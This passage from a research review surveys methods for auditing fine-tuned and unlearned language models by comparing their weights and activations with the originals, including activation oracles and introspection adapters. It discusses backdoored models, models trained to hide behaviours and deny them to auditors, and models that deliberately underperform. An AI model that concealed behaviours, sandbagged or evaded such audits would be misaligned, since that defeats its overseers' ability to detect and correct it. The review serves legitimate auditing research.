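The RMU result is much weaker. "Virus" and "covid" are more common than for the other models, but "biology" is not, and "bacteria" is more common for the circuit-breaker model. "Baking" appears 44 times, against at most 26 for any other model, which is about the same relative increase as for "virus", which appears 30 times, against at most 18. Someone who didn't already know the removed topic would have about as much reason to suspect baking as viruses.

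The way RMU changes the weights may explain part of this. According to Arditi and Chughtai, the RMU code changes only the neurons' output weights. If so, the weight change in the attention matrices is zero. A zero matrix has no main directions, so decomposing it returns arbitrary ones. At least half of the RMU model's list would then consist of conversations that are extreme along directions unrelated to the unlearning. Discarding the unchanged matrices first would be easy and might make the virus conversations far more prominent.

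Investigators may not need the weight directions for models like this one, which give nonsense answers. They could run the same 50,000 prompts through both models and look at the ones where only the unlearned model writes gibberish. Zhong and Raghunathan tested alternatives to WeightWatch only on backdoored models, so they did not compare it with this simple approach.

### How far the keyword counts can be trusted

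The researchers already knew which topic each model had unlearned when they searched for "hogwarts" and "virus". The counts therefore show that the topic is present in the list, but not that an investigator would have picked it out. A fairer test would compare every word's frequency in the extreme conversations with its frequency in all 50,000 and see which words are most overrepresented.

The samples also differed in size. The three chat models processed a million conversations each, 20 times as many as each unlearned model, and Zhong and Raghunathan warn against comparing the numbers quantitatively. The difference in size hardly affects the Harry Potter result, because Harry Potter comes up only two and four times for the other two unlearned models, which processed the same number of conversations. It matters more for the small differences in the RMU column.

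A more serious problem is that the six models all come from different originals. Which conversations are extreme depends partly on the original model, and the table doesn't separate this influence from the effects of unlearning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores each token by how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to it. The scores for two unrelated fine-tuned versions of the same model have a correlation of 0.78, which gives an idea of how large the original's influence can be. The paper therefore compares each token's score with its scores in at least five harmless fine-tuned versions of the same original. The same correction should help with unlearned models. The Harry Potter model, for example, could be compared with other fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B chat.

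The audit also can't find a topic that is missing from the conversations. If one conversation in 100,000 concerns the removed topic, a sample of 50,000 has a 61 percent chance of containing none. A sample of a million would almost certainly contain some. Zhong and Raghunathan write in their post *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring* that they can't prove or disprove the existence of a backdoor in a public model, because the trigger may not occur in their sample. They also call the method coarse-grained, since it assumes that the main directions of the weight change are the right units to interpret.

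Zhong and Raghunathan tried a form of the audit that doesn't start from chosen keywords, but only on the three chat models. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised ten conversations near the top of the range and ten near the bottom, using at most ten words for each group. Unexpectedly, several directions in OLMo concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and the researchers then found such prompts in about 0.1 percent of OLMo's fine-tuning data. Politics made up as much as 3.7 percent of that data but appeared in no summary, so a topic's absence from the summaries is only weak evidence that it was absent from the training data.

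The summaries can also omit a topic. In one direction for Llama, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme one, were about Chinese politics, and the other eight were unrelated. The ten-word summary mentioned only that the texts broke off in mid-sentence. A summary could omit a rare removed topic in the same way, so an investigator would do better to read the most extreme conversations individually as well.

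### Ranking texts by the length of the difference

Ranking texts by the length of their activation difference is simpler than WeightWatch, but it did poorly on three of the five backdoored models mentioned at the start. The table gives the share of prompts whose activation difference, measured where the model begins its answer, was longer than 98 percent of the differences for 5,000 WildChat prompts. WeightWatch detected 99 to 100 percent of the triggered prompts on all five models.

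| Backdoored model | Harmful prompts with the trigger | Harmful prompts without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97% | 39% |
| 2 | 96% | 85% |
| 3 | 12% | 72% |
| 4 | 52% | 73% |
| 5 | 20% | 70% |

On three of the models, length flagged harmful prompts *more* often when the trigger was absent. These models were trained both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger. WeightWatch can assign the two behaviors to separate directions, but length can't separate them.

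I would be wary of applying this result to unlearning, because the comparison there is usually cleaner.

An unlearned model differs from its immediate predecessor by one round of training with one main purpose, so there may be no other training change to confuse with the unlearning. RMU greatly changes a model's activations on hazardous prompts, and the length of the activation difference alone might rank these prompts above almost all other texts. Nobody appears to have reported this test on an unlearned model, though it needs only the two models and a varied set of texts.

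Leaving out the original model works less well. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the backdoored models' weights without subtracting the original's, they caught every triggered prompt on two of the five models but only 7 percent on another, with false alarms on about 10 percent of ordinary conversations.

### Searching the vocabulary

More recently, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the same decomposition without any conversations, turning the output directions *u*_*i* of their backdoored models into words. With the J++-lens, a word for the hidden behaviour ranked among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings, including versions trained to hide their trace from ADL. The method failed, but ADL still worked, when they shuffled the model's internal units or trained only the matrices that read activations, not those that write them.

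One of their backdoors partly resembles unlearning, because its trigger removes the model's refusals of harmful requests. In the fully fine-tuned version, the highest-ranked refusal word was 7th with the J++-lens, compared with 1,540th for ADL with the logit lens. But refusal words also ranked high for a control model trained to refuse the same requests. A singular vector's sign is arbitrary, so a reader has to check the words at both ends, and can tell from them that training affected refusals but not whether it strengthened or weakened them. This ambiguity would matter little to someone who already knows that the developer removed a topic. For RMU, however, the directions would still be mostly noise.

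Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the inputs that trigger a change. They took the input patterns *v*_*i* of the matrices that *read* activations, placed each vocabulary word in a short prompt, and measured how closely its activation matched these patterns in the first eight layers. For a model that had learned to mention whales whenever a prompt was about classical music, the top ten words included "bach", "strauss", "concerto", "handel", "sonata" and "mozart". For a model trained to criticise Elon Musk, "musk" ranked first. When they used the output directions from WeightWatch instead, the highest-ranked words on these subjects came 3,009th and 1,800th, respectively.

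A control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers also ranked these words high. The list therefore shows what the training texts were about rather than what the model learned to do, which is a drawback when looking for backdoors but useful for naming a removed topic. If a developer trains a model on passages about Harry Potter, the reading matrices may become more or less sensitive to "Hogwarts", and the word could rank high in either case. The method is therefore one of the more promising candidates for unlearned models, although nobody has tried it on one. It would find nothing in an RMU model if RMU leaves the reading matrices unchanged, and a retain set would add patterns of its own.

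### Keeping only the strongest part of the change

An investigator can also use the decomposition to build a simplified model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reduces every weight change to its strongest part and adds the result to the original model. It tests this on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. All the models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours.

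*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a post on the same work, describes how the researchers asked each simplified model 15 general questions about its unusual habits, after which GPT-5 made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 85 to 98 percent of cases for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but in only 18 to 38 percent for models that had learned it from example conversations. The researchers suggest that the strongest part holds the behaviour and the weaker parts hold the training to deny it, but they haven't verified this.

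Questioning the model would probably not work for unlearning. The document-trained models could repeat descriptions of their own behaviour that they had read, but a model that has forgotten Harry Potter has no such description to repeat. The simplification might still help. If the strongest part of an unlearning change removes the topic and the weaker parts repair the damage to other text, dropping the weaker parts could strengthen the topic's trace on unrelated text. An investigator could then use ADL to compare the simplified model with the original.

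It is hard to know in advance how many parts of the weight change to keep. On a model trained to exploit 52 biases, keeping only the strongest part revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed three biases. All of these models were trained with LoRA, which restricts the weight change to a few parts from the start, so results may differ with full fine-tuning.

The main directions can also be a poor guide to the kind of training that took place. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses them as a baseline for telling harmful fine-tuning from harmless, and they scored between 0.57 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only indirect evidence about WeightWatch, because the baseline used matrices inside the attention part rather than the ones WeightWatch uses, and it classified the weight changes without using any texts.

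## Which model does the reading

Patchscope and steering both need a language model to turn a vector into words, and Minder and colleagues used the fine-tuned model for this. If an investigator applied the same procedure to an unlearned model, that model would have to name the topic its developer trained it not to show. *Patchscopes* (2024), which introduced the technique, lets the experimenter insert a vector into the model it came from or a different one. An investigator with both the original and unlearned models can use either as the reader, or train a third model to do the reading.

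### Present, put into words, or guessed

Suppose the reversed activation difference for the Harry Potter model points towards "Hogwarts". The unlearned model might turn this vector into a generic word such as "school", while the original model might turn it into "Hogwarts". But the original model might also produce "Hogwarts" from a vector that pointed only towards magic and boarding schools, because Hogwarts is the most famous magical boarding school.

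The reader's answer, right or wrong, doesn't prove whether the vector contains the topic. An experimenter can check for the information by training a probe, a simple classifier that sorts vectors with known labels. Inserting a vector that certainly contains the information, such as the original model's activation for "Hogwarts", tests whether the reader can put it into words. The experimenter can also estimate how much the reader guesses by inserting vectors from models with a different history and counting how often the same answer comes up.

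Steering can mix all of this in a single sentence. For example, Zhong and Raghunathan's steered Harry Potter model put Aragog in the right series but named the wrong author. Xiang and colleagues computed their steering direction from questions about other authors, so the facts they recovered must have come from the unlearned model's own weights.

How badly unlearning impairs a reader depends on which layers it changed. RMU changes only a few early ones, layers 6 to 8 in the model that *Representational Inertia* (2026) examined. Patchscope inserts the vector at the middle layer, so the vector passes only through layers that RMU left unchanged, and the original and unlearned models should give nearly identical lists. Steering is riskier because every word the model writes is fed back through all the layers, including the changed ones. As soon as an RMU model writes "virus", those layers may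 add noise to that token's activations. Methods that train all the layers can also impair the upper half of the reader.

*Representational Inertia* also found that unlearned models answered test questions correctly again when they received the original model's activations for the whole question, and that those activations supplied the answer. An unlearned model can therefore use information from another model, though choosing a multiple-choice option is easier than naming a topic.

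### What the reader already knows

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether a reader's answers come from the activations or from its own knowledge. The study used Patchscope and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains the reader to answer questions about activations. An established benchmark asks the reader for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. LIT with Llama 3.1 8B answered 64 percent of these questions correctly, and the same model did equally well when given only the text, without activations. Success on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a reader has extracted anything from the activations beyond the text.

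For a stricter test, they trained a model on biographies of invented people whose home countries, favourite foods and other attributes were invented too. A reader then had to state these attributes from the model's activations on questions about the people. The table gives the average accuracy over six attributes.

| Which model had learned the invented facts | Patchscope | LIT |
| --- | --- | --- |
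| Only the model that supplied the activations | 0% | 0% |
| Both models | 35% | 24% |
| Only the reader | 37% | 27% |

The last two rows come from an easier version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and Patchscope gets several attempts, so some successes are luck. Even so, the readers did no worse when the other model had no information about the invented people. They apparently got the name from the activations and supplied the fact themselves.

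None of these models was unlearned, but the rows correspond roughly to an investigator's options. An original model reading the unlearned model's activations corresponds to the last row. If the text mentions Hermione, it can answer "Harry Potter" whatever the unlearning did. An average difference over unrelated text contains no such name, so the reader can't identify the topic this way, though it can still guess. An unlearned model reading the original's activations corresponds to the first row, but it has an advantage over the readers in that test, because they had no exposure to the invented answers and the Harry Potter model sometimes still writes "Hogwarts".

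A model from another family wouldn't share the unlearned model's gaps, but it would probably read its activations badly. When Ministral 8B read Llama's activations with LIT, accuracy on the established benchmark was between 0 and 20 percent, depending on the category, compared with 41 to 84 percent when Llama read them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference when they trained several models to describe directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each description by how well it predicted where the direction would be active, with 100 for a perfect correlation. On activation differences, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32 to 34 as its own reader, and its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 32. Qwen3 8B scored 12, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 21 at best.

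They suggest that a reader does well when its activations resemble the target's. If so, the original should read an unlearned model's vectors well, because the two are closely related. However, these were differences between two texts in one model, not between two models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that starting a reader from the target model usually works better. It also cites a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting for how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'. The advantage may therefore come from similar activations rather than a model's special access to itself.

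### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of the original model to answer plain-language questions about activations. The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- In 600,000, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts the words before or after it.
- In 336,000, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
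- In 64,000, it answers questions about the instructions a chatbot was following, such as what tone it had to adopt.

All the activations come from the original model, at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about ten hours on one GPU.

To insert a vector *v*, the experimenter puts a question mark in the oracle's prompt as a placeholder and changes its activation *h* after the second layer:

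*h*_new = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The formula rescales *v* to the length of the placeholder's own activation, so the oracle receives only the direction. Unlike with Patchscope, the investigator doesn't have to search for a scaling factor. But, as with ADL, a tiny accidental difference then has as much influence as a large one. The oracle also isn't trained to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often gives wrong answers when its confidence is low.

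The choice of starting model also matters more here than it does for Patchscope, because the vector is inserted early and passes through almost every layer, including the ones that RMU changes. An oracle built from the original model, as in these experiments, avoids those changes.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on activation differences from six models fine-tuned on bad advice, though the oracles had never seen such differences in training. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first ten tokens of the request for a barista joke, then inserted the differences into the oracle with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The GPT-5 agent from the ADL experiments then interpreted ten of the oracle's answers. It scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with ADL, which means it identified the rough topic.

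The other tests used the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting anything. On 20 models, each with a secret word, the oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In a test with fictional people, it gave the right attribute about 14 percent of the time on open models, compared with 5 percent for an untrained reader. Only the fine-tuned model had learned these facts, so a reader can sometimes state a fact it never learned, at least when the answer is an ordinary word such as "pizza".

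Karvonen and colleagues did not test an unlearned model. Unlearning should be easier for an oracle in one respect, because the original model can describe everything the developer removed. But the same knowledge also makes its guesses sound more plausible, and the vector may point away from the topic.

Results from a related method suggest that readers won't mention what a vector points away from. Natural language autoencoders learn to describe an activation in words well enough that a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tried them on vectors built by adding and subtracting word activations, as in an analogy. The descriptions mostly named the word that the analogy led to and rarely named the subtracted word. This is another reason to read the reversed difference as well. On models that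 hid a secret word, the method recovered the word from the difference in most cases, but it did worse than the best diffing methods on models with broader misbehaviour.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a good control for guessing. It applies readers trained on four original models to twelve fine-tuned copies, three per original, each hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The readers' descriptions contained the right word at 14 to 27 percent of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 percent. The three copies of each original received the same user message, so the message can't explain the gap. For unlearning, the equivalent would be to remove a different topic from each of several copies of the same original and check that the reader's answer changes with the topic.

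### Blind spots in oracles

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the activations of the model under investigation can make the oracle worse at naming what the investigator is looking for.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Some copies gave helpful hints without saying the word, while others refused to reveal anything. For each copy, they trained an oracle with the method of Karvonen and colleagues, changing only which model supplied the activations. They then asked the oracles to identify the hidden words. The table shows the results for copies that gave hints and were trained only on the guessing game.

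| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or a close association |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy that hid a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy that hid the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was bad at naming "leaf" but could still name most of the other words. The pattern also held for a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon". The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

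A likely explanation is that the hidden word left a trace in the activations throughout the oracle's training, but none of the training questions were about that word. The oracle could then answer those questions better by ignoring the trace. This fits the results, but Bersia and Gaintseva didn't identify the exact mechanism.

The activations still contained the information. Oracles trained on the original model could read it, and probes on the fine-tuned models' activations identified the hidden word almost perfectly. The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems, because activations from the same fine-tuned model appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could succeed by recognising the model. Probes inside the oracles that failed to name the word provide better evidence, because they identified it with accuracy far above the 20 percent expected from guessing. The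 probability of the right word recovered most when Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23. The oracle's activations contained the word, but its training had changed how the later layers turned it into an answer.

The experiment covered one base model, five words and no unlearned models. An unlearned model's activations would contain a shift away from the topic, if anything, and an oracle might not learn to ignore that shift in the same way. The gap between oracles was also smaller on copies that refused to reveal the word, partly because all the oracles did worse on them. Still, the experiment gives a reason to train the oracle on the original model's activations, which also takes less compute when examining several unlearned versions of one model.

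The result also makes it harder to interpret cases where an unlearned model, used as the reader, doesn't name the removed topic. Training a model to hide a word is different from training it to forget a topic, but both can leave information inside the model that its later layers no longer turn into output.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Diff interpretation tuning has the changed model describe its own change, without using the vector. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train one small set of added weights, called an adapter, that works on many fine-tuned versions of the same original model. Each training example consists of a fine-tuned model, a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and the correct answer. For a model trained to make references to Harry Potter, the answer would be "Harry Potter".

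They made 4,760 such models for the main test, each with its own topic. A model brought up its topic only if the prompt began with a code whose first three digits were a secret trigger. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the models and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded how closely the adapter's answer matched the true topic, on a scale from 1 to 5. With Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76, compared with 1.38 for a method that asked the fine-tuned model 20 ordinary questions and guessed the topic from its replies. The adapter had no access to the triggers, and it scored almost as well when an invisible character replaced the code.

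The failures matter more for unlearning. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the trigger instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. They suggest that a changed model can identify what it tends to produce by starting to produce it, whereas identifying the input that triggers a behaviour requires running a learned detector backwards. In an unlearned model, the removed topic is on the input side, because questions about it make the model answer badly. The triggers were three arbitrary digits, which are harder to recover than a topic with thousands of related words, so adapters would probably do better than zero on removed topics, but the 4.76 comes from the easier task of reporting what a model tends to produce.

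Adapters also failed to transfer between tasks. A second adapter, trained to summarise the news event behind a set of fictional articles, scored 4.22 on that task with Qwen3-4B but only 1.22 on hidden topics, about the same as asking the fine-tuned model. An adapter trained on models that gained a topic would therefore probably not work on models that lost one. Goel and colleagues tested no unlearned models, but their method could be extended to them by unlearning a few thousand topics separately, labelling each model with the topic it lost, and training an adapter on those models.

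Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, achieved much broader transfer with larger models, more varied training and a second stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. On AuditBench, an agent with their adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool.

Their test closest to unlearning used two models that had learned to conceal abilities they still had. Ten other detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0 percent of the models' responses mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8 percent for models that had other hidden behaviours. But the responses did not name the specific behaviour, so this is closer to detecting that something has been suppressed than to identifying what it is. The training set had also included 28 models that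 concealed abilities, such as one that answered maths questions correctly only with a password.

Inputs were also a problem when Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter revealed the compliance at least once in seven of the models but never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the ciphers' names had appeared only in the users' messages, which the models had never learned to write.

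In all these methods, the changed model does the reading, and the adapter can't compare it with the original. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, give the adapter both sides. At each layer it changes, their adapter receives the output of the original weights and the part that fine-tuning added as two separate inputs:

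update = *B* [*A*_1 · norm(*W*_original *a*) ; *A*_2 · norm(Δ*W* *a*)]

Here *a* is the vector entering the layer, Δ*W* is the weight change, and the semicolon joins the two results end to end. The adapter learns the matrices *A*_1, *A*_2 and *B*. On 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, this version generally described changes in safety better than an ordinary adapter. The design needs Δ*W* on its own, which someone with both models can get by subtracting the original weights from the unlearned ones. But Yoshida and colleagues trained the adapter to report whether a model had become safer or riskier in areas such as violence and cybercrime, so it has never been used to name a removed topic.

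## How training choices change what can be read

Most unlearning methods also train on a retain set, so the training covers far more than the removed topic. Researchers have tested something similar by mixing unrelated text into the data used to fine-tune models on a new topic, with conflicting results. In one set of experiments, even a little unrelated text weakened the topic's trace. In another, adding an equal amount of unrelated text often made no difference and sometimes made the topic easier to read.

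### Adding unrelated text

For *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues retrained three small models, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on three of their false stories. Each model saw 40,000 documents about its story. The researchers varied only the amount of ordinary web text they added, from none to 80,000 samples, or two for each story document.

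They also measured how strongly each model's answers supported its story, averaging three tests: choosing between the true and false versions, answering an open question on the subject, and reasoning about which of two accounts was more likely to be true.

The trace was already much weaker at a ratio of 1:0.1 (40,000 documents to 4,000 web samples). In Llama it fell immediately to the level of the controls, but Llama's belief in the story was also weaker. Qwen and Gemma lost their traces more gradually and kept more of the belief, and Qwen's token lists always contained some relevant words. At 1:2, steering no longer made any model's output noticeably closer to its training documents. The agents that interpreted the readouts failed sooner. At 1:1, none averaged above grade 2, which requires only the rough topic.

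Weaker learning partly explains this. When Minder and colleagues used fewer documents and no web text, both the trace and the belief weakened. But in Qwen and Gemma, mixing in unrelated web text weakened the trace much more than the belief, so that text must also have had its own effect.

They also repeated their editing test, which replaces the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's. In the 1:2 models, this hurt predictions on the training documents about half as much as in the unmixed models. On web text, it made predictions slightly worse, whereas it had improved them in two of the three unmixed models. They attribute this to the average difference now also reflecting what the model learned from the web text. An unlearned model's average difference could likewise contain traces of its retain set. If the retain set consists of encyclopaedia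 articles, an investigator might read an encyclopaedic style from the difference and mistake it for a clue to the topic.

When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chat data into the bad-advice training, the trace became weaker, but the agent still scored higher than a black-box agent with fifty prompts. Kocher and colleagues rank tokens by how much training changed their output scores. They compared this method with ADL at mixing ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. Their method found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and agents using it described the training better. So some of the information that ADL loses through dilution is still in the model.

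### The same behaviour from different training

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how much readability depends on the way a model acquired its behaviour. They trained 61 models, based on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to show one of three behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes in conversations about food, or mentioning submarines in conversations about the military.

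They used seven training methods. For six of them, they trained a finished chat model further on documents, on example conversations, or with DPO on pairs of answers in which only the preferred one showed the behaviour, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, which they call integrated DPO, they reran a whole stage of ordinary chat training on about 378,000 pairs of answers, of which they had altered or added less than 2.5 percent. This approximates how a model picks up a behaviour during normal training.

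A model may be easier to read simply because it shows a behaviour more strongly. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until the versions showed each behaviour about equally often. In the OLMo models, the behaviour appeared in about 28 percent of answers about cakes, 12 percent of those about food and 77 percent of those about the military. On unrelated prompts, it appeared in only 0.14 percent of answers on average.

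Their main reading tool was an activation oracle, which they gave activation differences from 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviours. A language model then tried to identify the behaviour from the oracle's descriptions alone, and a second model, which was given the correct answer, graded the attempts.

Across eight comparisons between mixed and unmixed OLMo models, mixing substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and barely changed it in four. Mixed models tended to be somewhat harder to read with the logit lens, but many scores were too close to noise to compare.

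### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ in more than the reading tool.

| | Minder and colleagues | Szablewski and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept constant | Number of documents about the story | How often the model shows the behaviour |
| Examples in further training | 40,000, plus any web text | 224 to 13,504 for OLMo, including unrelated data |
| Unrelated data | Web text | Web text for documents, chat data for the other methods |
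| Model used for comparison | The chat model before fine-tuning | An earlier version, from before the DPO stage |

When models are matched on how often they show a behaviour, extra training can make up for dilution. For example, the mixed cake model trained with DPO saw about 6,750 cake examples, while the unmixed one needed 2,688 to show the behaviour as often. Minder and colleagues instead kept the number of documents fixed, so their mixed models could end up with weaker beliefs. Unlearning is closer to the matched design, because developers tend to keep training until the model has forgotten enough.

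The amount of training probably matters too. False baking tips were easy to read after training on 40,000 documents, but Szablewski and colleagues found their cake models generally hard to read even without mixing. If the trace is already faint, mixing can remove little more. Their comparison model also made the task harder, because the activation difference included the effects of ordinary DPO training. Comparing an unlearned model with its immediate predecessor avoids this problem.

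Szablewski and colleagues discovered after their experiments that about 36 percent of the chat dataset they used for mixing was duplicates, so their mixed models probably saw less varied data than intended. This doesn't affect the versions trained on documents, which used web text.

All else equal, dilution probably weakens the trace. But the amount and type of training can matter just as much, so the presence of a retain set is not enough to predict that an investigator will fail.

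### Objective, data source and architecture

The submarine models show how large these other effects can be. The last column below gives the share of probability that the logit lens, applied to the activation difference at the last layer, assigned to words related to the behaviour.

| Training of the OLMo submarine model | Answers about the military that mention submarines | Probability on related words |
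| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The five models behave almost identically, but the probability on related words varies twentyfold. Szablewski and colleagues left out the submarine models trained on documents because an investigator could often identify the behaviour from those models' ordinary answers, without using activations. The judge that marked words as related knew the behaviour, so the table shows that the words are present but not that someone without that knowledge would have noticed them. Some of the chat data used to compute the differences may also have been about the military.

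Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for both the oracle and steering in nearly every case. If the same holds for unlearning, a topic removed during a larger round of training would be harder to read than one removed in a separate last step. Otherwise, the order of the training methods changed from one behaviour to the next, so no objective was reliably easy or hard to read. The order also depended on the tool. With the logit lens, integrated DPO was one of the more readable methods for the preference for Italian food.

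The source of the training data affected how easily the models could be read, even when the behaviour and method stayed the same. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained some of the submarine models on fully synthetic examples, the new versions were generally harder to read, though by widely varying amounts. If two developers remove the same topic using different forget sets, the traces they leave may therefore differ considerably in how easy they are to read.

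The effect of architecture was less consistent. The training methods ranked similarly for OLMo and Gemma on Italian food, but quite differently on cakes. Shuffling the training data changed little, though Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake models, whose scores were mostly low anyway.

The best layer also varied. The logit lens usually worked better on the last two layers than on the middle one. Steering worked best at the middle layer for Italian food but at later layers for submarines. Measurements by Xiang and colleagues suggest that the middle layer may also be too early for unlearned models.

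### Distillation

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers, had the largest effect. Szablewski and colleagues had their trained Gemma and OLMo models answer prompts, then trained a clean model from the other family on those answers. They matched these students to their teachers' behaviour, but the oracle's accuracy averaged only 16.3 percent on the students, compared with 41.1 percent on directly trained models of the same architecture.

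The result depended strongly on how the teacher had learned the behaviour.

| Teacher trained with | Oracle accuracy on its students |
| --- | --- |
| DPO | 5.6% |
| Conversations | 28.9% |
| Documents | 21.7% |

Directly trained models may be easy to read partly because their training texts have an unnatural style. A student is trained instead on answers that show the behaviour in the teacher's usual style, so it should not acquire the same stylistic bias. Students whose teachers were instructed to show the behaviour, rather than trained to, were an exception and often scored high. But some of these students also showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts or revealed it in their ordinary answers, which confounds the comparison.

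Some unlearning resembles distillation. The Harry Potter model, for instance, learned to reproduce predictions that Eldan and Russinovich had derived largely from the original model. If unnatural training text causes much of the readable trace, training on such predictions may leave a smaller trace than training on a forget set full of artificial refusals. A developer could also train a fresh copy of the original on an unlearned model's answers. But while the students in the experiment only had to gain a behaviour, this copy would start with all the knowledge, and imitating answers might not remove it.

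### Where a retain set differs from dilution

A retain set is most like dilution when the developer simply trains the model to predict retain text. Minder and colleagues did this with web text, except that a developer using a retain set can also weight the retain loss. Multiplying that weight by ten has about the same average effect as using ten times as much retain text.

The experiments may overstate how much of the trace an investigator would lose, because their models had shifted towards a subject, and training on ordinary retain text penalises that much more than a shift away from one.

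The likeness fails when the retain loss holds activations in place, as it does in RMU and CRISP. Suppose *d* is the average activation difference over all the tokens of the retain set, and *e* is how far the difference at a particular token departs from that average. Because *e* averages to zero, the average squared difference splits into two parts:

average of ‖*d* + *e*‖² = ‖*d*‖² + average of ‖*e*‖²

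RMU's retain loss directly penalises the average difference in activations between the original and unlearned models. Diluting the training data with web text penalises a shift in activations only if it makes predictions worse. A shift along a direction that hardly affects the next token is therefore barely penalised under dilution, but RMU penalises it as much as any other shift of the same length.

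The split also limits how large the average difference can be. If activations have a length of 10 and the average squared difference on retain text is 0.04, then *d* is at most 0.2 long, or 2 percent of an activation. That may still be readable, since ADL averages over thousands of texts and then rescales the result. Three gaps could leave room for a larger shift:

- **Position.** The loss covers whole texts, while ADL reads only the first five tokens. In a text of 500 tokens, a shift that affects only the first five adds just a hundredth of its squared length to the loss.
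- **Type of text.** A retain set of encyclopaedia articles may not hold activations in place on shopping pages or forum posts.
- **Layer.** If training changes nothing above the layer where the loss applies, matching activations there also gives matching activations in all later layers. A method that trains later layers as well leaves them free to shift.

Retain sets can also be closely related to the removed topic, unlike web text mixed into documents about cakes. If the forget set covers engineered pathogens and the retain set covers ordinary biology, the retain loss discourages a general shift away from biology. Any remaining trace might then be more specific to pathogens, or there might be no trace.

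### What a fair test of naming needs

A fair test would remove several topics with several methods, since Szablewski and colleagues found that readability can change with the subject, the training method, the data and the original model. Success on a single well-known model could be due to a lucky combination of these factors. Five topics, four methods and two original models, for example, would give 40 unlearned models to compare with their originals.

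The models should also have forgotten their topics to about the same degree. One way to measure this is

forgetting = (original's score − unlearned model's score) / (original's score − score for guessing)

The original Zephyr model scored 64 percent on hazardous biology and the RMU version scored 31 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent. The RMU version therefore lost 33 of the original's 39 points above guessing, or 85 percent. If an NPO version had dropped only to 40 percent, a fainter trace might just mean that it had forgotten less. The models being compared should also have similar damage to other subjects, because an investigator might recognise a broken model more easily without learning anything about the removed topic. Testing each method at several levels of forgetting would show how much the trace depends on the level. Szablewski and colleagues suggest doing this for trained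 behaviours.

The test also needs pairs of models in which nobody removed a topic. The experimenters could train a copy of the original on the retain set alone, for as many steps as the unlearning took, and ask the investigator which topic is missing. If the investigator confidently names one, such as medicine, its answers for unlearned models deserve less trust. These pairs are a stricter control than the two identical copies that Kassem and colleagues used to check Delta-Crosscoder, because identical copies have no incidental differences that the investigator could misread.

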